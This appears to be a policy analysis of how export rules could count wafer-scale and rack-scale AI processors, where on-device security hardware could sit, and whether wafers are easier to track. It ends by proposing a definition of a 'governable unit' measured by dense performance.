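| Processor dies | 1 | 25 | 16 | 144 |
| Packages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| Wafer-sized assemblies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H100s with the same dense 16-bit rate | 13–16 | 9 | 18–91 | 291 |

If each die counts as one chip, a Dojo tile counts as 25 chips and a WSE-3 as one, although the tile computes only 58 to 72% as fast as the WSE-3. Under a rule that let operators connect no more than 256 dies, one operator could link 256 WSE-3s, with the computing power of 3,200 to 4,000 H100s, while another could link 256 of Dojo's D1 dies, with the power of 94 H100s. If memory dies also counted, an SoW-X would count as more than a thousand chips, because each of its 80 memory stacks contains about a dozen dies.

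If each package counts as one chip, a WSE-3 counts the same as an H100, even though its dense 16-bit throughput is 13 to 16 times as high. Designers could also lower their count by making packages bigger. For example, the 16 processors in an SoW-X would count as 16 chips if packaged separately but as one if they shared a carrier.

A special category for wafer-sized assemblies would not cover the NVL72 rack, which has about 20 times the WSE-3's computing power. It would also need an arbitrary minimum size. Intel's 240 mm test package is bigger than an SoW-X but isn't built on a wafer, and TSMC plans ordinary packages about a third as large as SoW-X.

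Counting sealed systems treats an NVL72 as equal to a CS-3. The count also depends on how the hardware is divided into cabinets, since a CS-4 holds three wafers and a customer could buy 72 GPUs as one NVL72 or as nine smaller servers. Someone could also remove GPUs from a rack without changing the number of racks.

Converting everything into H100s avoids these results, but the count then depends on the measure. At 8 bits, a WSE-3 equals only 6 to 8 H100s, because shorter numbers don't make it any faster. It equals about 6,300 H100s by memory bandwidth but roughly half of one by memory capacity, since an H100 has 80 GB. Dense arithmetic is a reasonable basis for a rule on training, while bandwidth better indicates how fast a device can answer a single user.

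### Where the security hardware could go

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor on the AI processor's own die, on a small die beside it, in the HBM or in a network card. They are especially interested in an interlock, a component on the only path by which data enters or leaves the device. It would have access to all the traffic, and encryption would stop an attacker from reading or changing the data outside the device.

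Encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, by their estimate. For the 900 GB per second that an H100 exchanges over NVLink, that is equivalent to about 3% of the chip's 8-bit computing rate. The same method gives these costs for other devices:

| Where the protected boundary runs | Traffic in both directions, TB/s | Encryption work, share of computing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Around a WSE-3 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.2% |
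| Around each D1 die | 16 | 330% |
| Around a Dojo tile | 36 | 30% |
| Around each Rubin GPU | 3 | 1.3% |
| Around an NVL72 | 32 | 0.2% |

Dedicated circuits would probably do this work, so the percentages only roughly indicate how much hardware it would need. Even so, they support quite different boundaries for each design.

The WSE-3's slow outside links make it easy to protect. The programmable chips that convert its signals to Ethernet would be a natural place for an interlock, and Petrie and Aarne note that outsiders can audit the configuration of programmable chips. But a thief could take the wafer and build new converters for it, so the wafer also needs its own identity.

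A security component on the wafer would appear 84 times, because Cerebras has to print the same circuits in every field. Cerebras could activate one as the wafer's root of trust, the component whose keys all the other checks rely on, and keep the rest as spares. It could also use all 84. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks. Each one turns off essential circuits unless it has recently received authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

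The repeating grid suits that design, but manufacturing defects would complicate it. If the wafer could keep using cores whose security block was defective, an attacker could get around the security by making working blocks look defective. Cerebras would have to permanently disable every core with a defective block. It could probably spare them, since each wafer has 70,000 more cores than customers can use.

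Protecting each die on a Dojo tile separately would take far too much computation, because encrypting everything the D1s send to each other would require more than three times the computing power they have. It would make more sense to enclose the whole tile, leave the traffic inside unencrypted and place interlocks in the 40 I/O dies, through which all outside data passes. That would still take a lot of computation, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that checking random samples of the data could provide partial protection with much less. Each D1 could also have its own key, which would make dies stolen before assembly harder to use. The tile's identity could then be a signed list of its 25 keys.

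SoW-X is easier to adapt because it can hold different kinds of dies. TSMC could add a small security die to the carrier and use the same audited design for every customer. Petrie and Aarne also see promise in HBM, which would suit SoW-X but not the WSE-3 or the D1.

In an NVL72, each GPU can have its own root of trust. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that Nvidia's GPUs already have 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which could take on this role with new firmware. The network card is easier to replace, but data that the 72 GPUs exchange over NVLink doesn't pass through it. A guarantee processor there would have to read the GPUs' memory to determine how a model was divided among them.

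Petrie and Aarne expect a large enclosure, such as a sealed rack, to be quicker to develop than one for each chip. However, a large enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and an attacker who opens it gets more hardware. They also consider grids of processors harder to seal than an NVL72, since one failed device disrupts the routes through the grid. The Dojo tile and the WSE-3 can route around failures, so they are better suited to permanent sealing than an ordinary grid.

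Cooling and power equipment occupies both faces of the WSE-3, so an enclosure would have to surround that equipment too and let pipes and cables through. The CS-4's removable backpack would be a convenient boundary.

Some enclosures would destroy the processor if they detected tampering. On a WSE-3, a false alarm could waste a wafer that costs about $20,000, excluding custom masks, plus the labour of replacing it. On SoW-X, it could waste 16 large processors and up to 80 HBM stacks.

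Cerebras probably couldn't add a new security component to its wafer soon. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security, and Cerebras plans to release its next processor in 2027. An interlock in the converters could come earlier.

### Whether wafers are easier to govern

One argument for wafers is that there are fewer of them to track. OpenAI's order could cover about 17,000 wafers, which together match the dense 16-bit computing rate of roughly 480,000 H100s, so a complete register of the wafers would be far shorter than one of equivalent H100s.

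The advantage largely disappears if inspectors check a random sample. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing device, they have to check about 3/f devices, where f is the missing share. Suppose someone diverts the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or about 0.2% of the total:

3 / 0.0021 ≈ 1,400

Inspectors who sample have to check about 1,400 devices, whether the total consists of wafers or H100s. Using wafers instead of H100s therefore reduces the work of a full count much more than the work of a sample.

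Wafer-scale processors are also easier to track when few companies make them. Cerebras assembles its systems in-house, so it could give each wafer an identity and record its first destination in one place. But CNAS makes much the same argument about advanced chips in general, because only a few countries are involved in making them. SoW-X could be harder to track than GPUs, since each customer would bring its own processor and system design.

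Wafers are also harder to smuggle. A person could hide an H100 in luggage, but a bare WSE-3 is useless without its custom power and cooling equipment. Someone could still divert complete systems, and their power use would hardly stand out in a data centre. The CS-4's removable modules may make wafers easier to move. Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive unannounced so that operators can't move hardware out of sight first. This applies to wafers too.

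The best argument for wafers is that Cerebras often runs them itself. It knows where those machines are, has a contract with each customer and can cut off access without a hardware lock. A data centre it ran abroad could probably use the attestation option in Huizenga's amendment, while a buyer running its own CS-3s might need audits or location checks. Nvidia is moving towards similar oversight of its GPUs. Faisal reports that the company will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits.

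However, a machine's location doesn't show who is using it. G42 could use its Cerebras supercomputers in California from Abu Dhabi, and Huizenga's amendment wouldn't apply to hardware in the United States. One of the other bills that Scott approved would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A regulator that relied on Cerebras to enforce such limits would also have to check how well the company knew its customers and whether they resold access.

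The main argument against wafers is that each mistake matters more. Losing track of ten WSE-3s means losing track of as much computing power as 130 to 160 H100s, and one broken enclosure exposes an entire wafer. The wafer's small memory limits the damage somewhat, because anyone who wanted to serve a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to divert dozens of wafers.

Custom hardware also makes security more expensive. Many of Petrie and Aarne's options use HBM, standard expansion slots or replaceable network cards, so Cerebras would have to adapt those options and spread the cost over far fewer devices than Nvidia sells. Cerebras's low off-wafer bandwidth makes this simpler, but someone still has to design and test the changes.

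On balance, wafers that Cerebras runs itself look easier to govern than GPUs that many companies own. The case is much weaker for wafers Cerebras sells, and weaker still for a future SoW-X that many customers might build in different ways.

### A definition for all four designs

None of these proposals defines a unit that gives sensible counts for all four designs. The wording below is analysis rather than a published proposal. It separates a unit's identity from its quantity of computing power:

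> A governable unit is the smallest assembly of AI processors that someone could remove and run elsewhere without equipment for making chips or bonding dies. It is measured by the total dense performance of its processors.

By this definition, a WSE-3, a Dojo tile and an SoW-X are each one unit. The WSE-3 is equivalent to 13 to 16 H100s at 16 bits and the Dojo tile to 9, while the SoW-X's equivalent depends on the customer's processors. An NVL72 contains 72 units, because a repair shop with the right tools could move a packaged GPU to another board. Each of those GPUs is equivalent to about 4 H100s. Every unit would need one identity, even if it contained several security components.

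The wording resembles the existing export definitions, which already depend on whether people can normally take a device apart. A designer couldn't reduce the total by putting the same processors in larger packages, and cutting a wafer into working pieces would create more units without increasing the total. A limit on joining units would apply to their combined performance, not their number.

The definition still needs a rule for changes in speed. The WSE-3 Turbo's higher clock speed makes the same silicon equivalent to 25 to 31 H100s. A regulator could record the highest rate any available system allows, or require the owner to report an upgrade. It would also have to reconsider the boundary if repair shops learned to remove working dies from a hardened carrier.

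A rule that covers the speed of running models should also record memory bandwidth, including SRAM bandwidth. A threshold on a cluster's total performance could make disputes over individual chips less important, but inspectors would still need identifiable units to check what the cluster contained.
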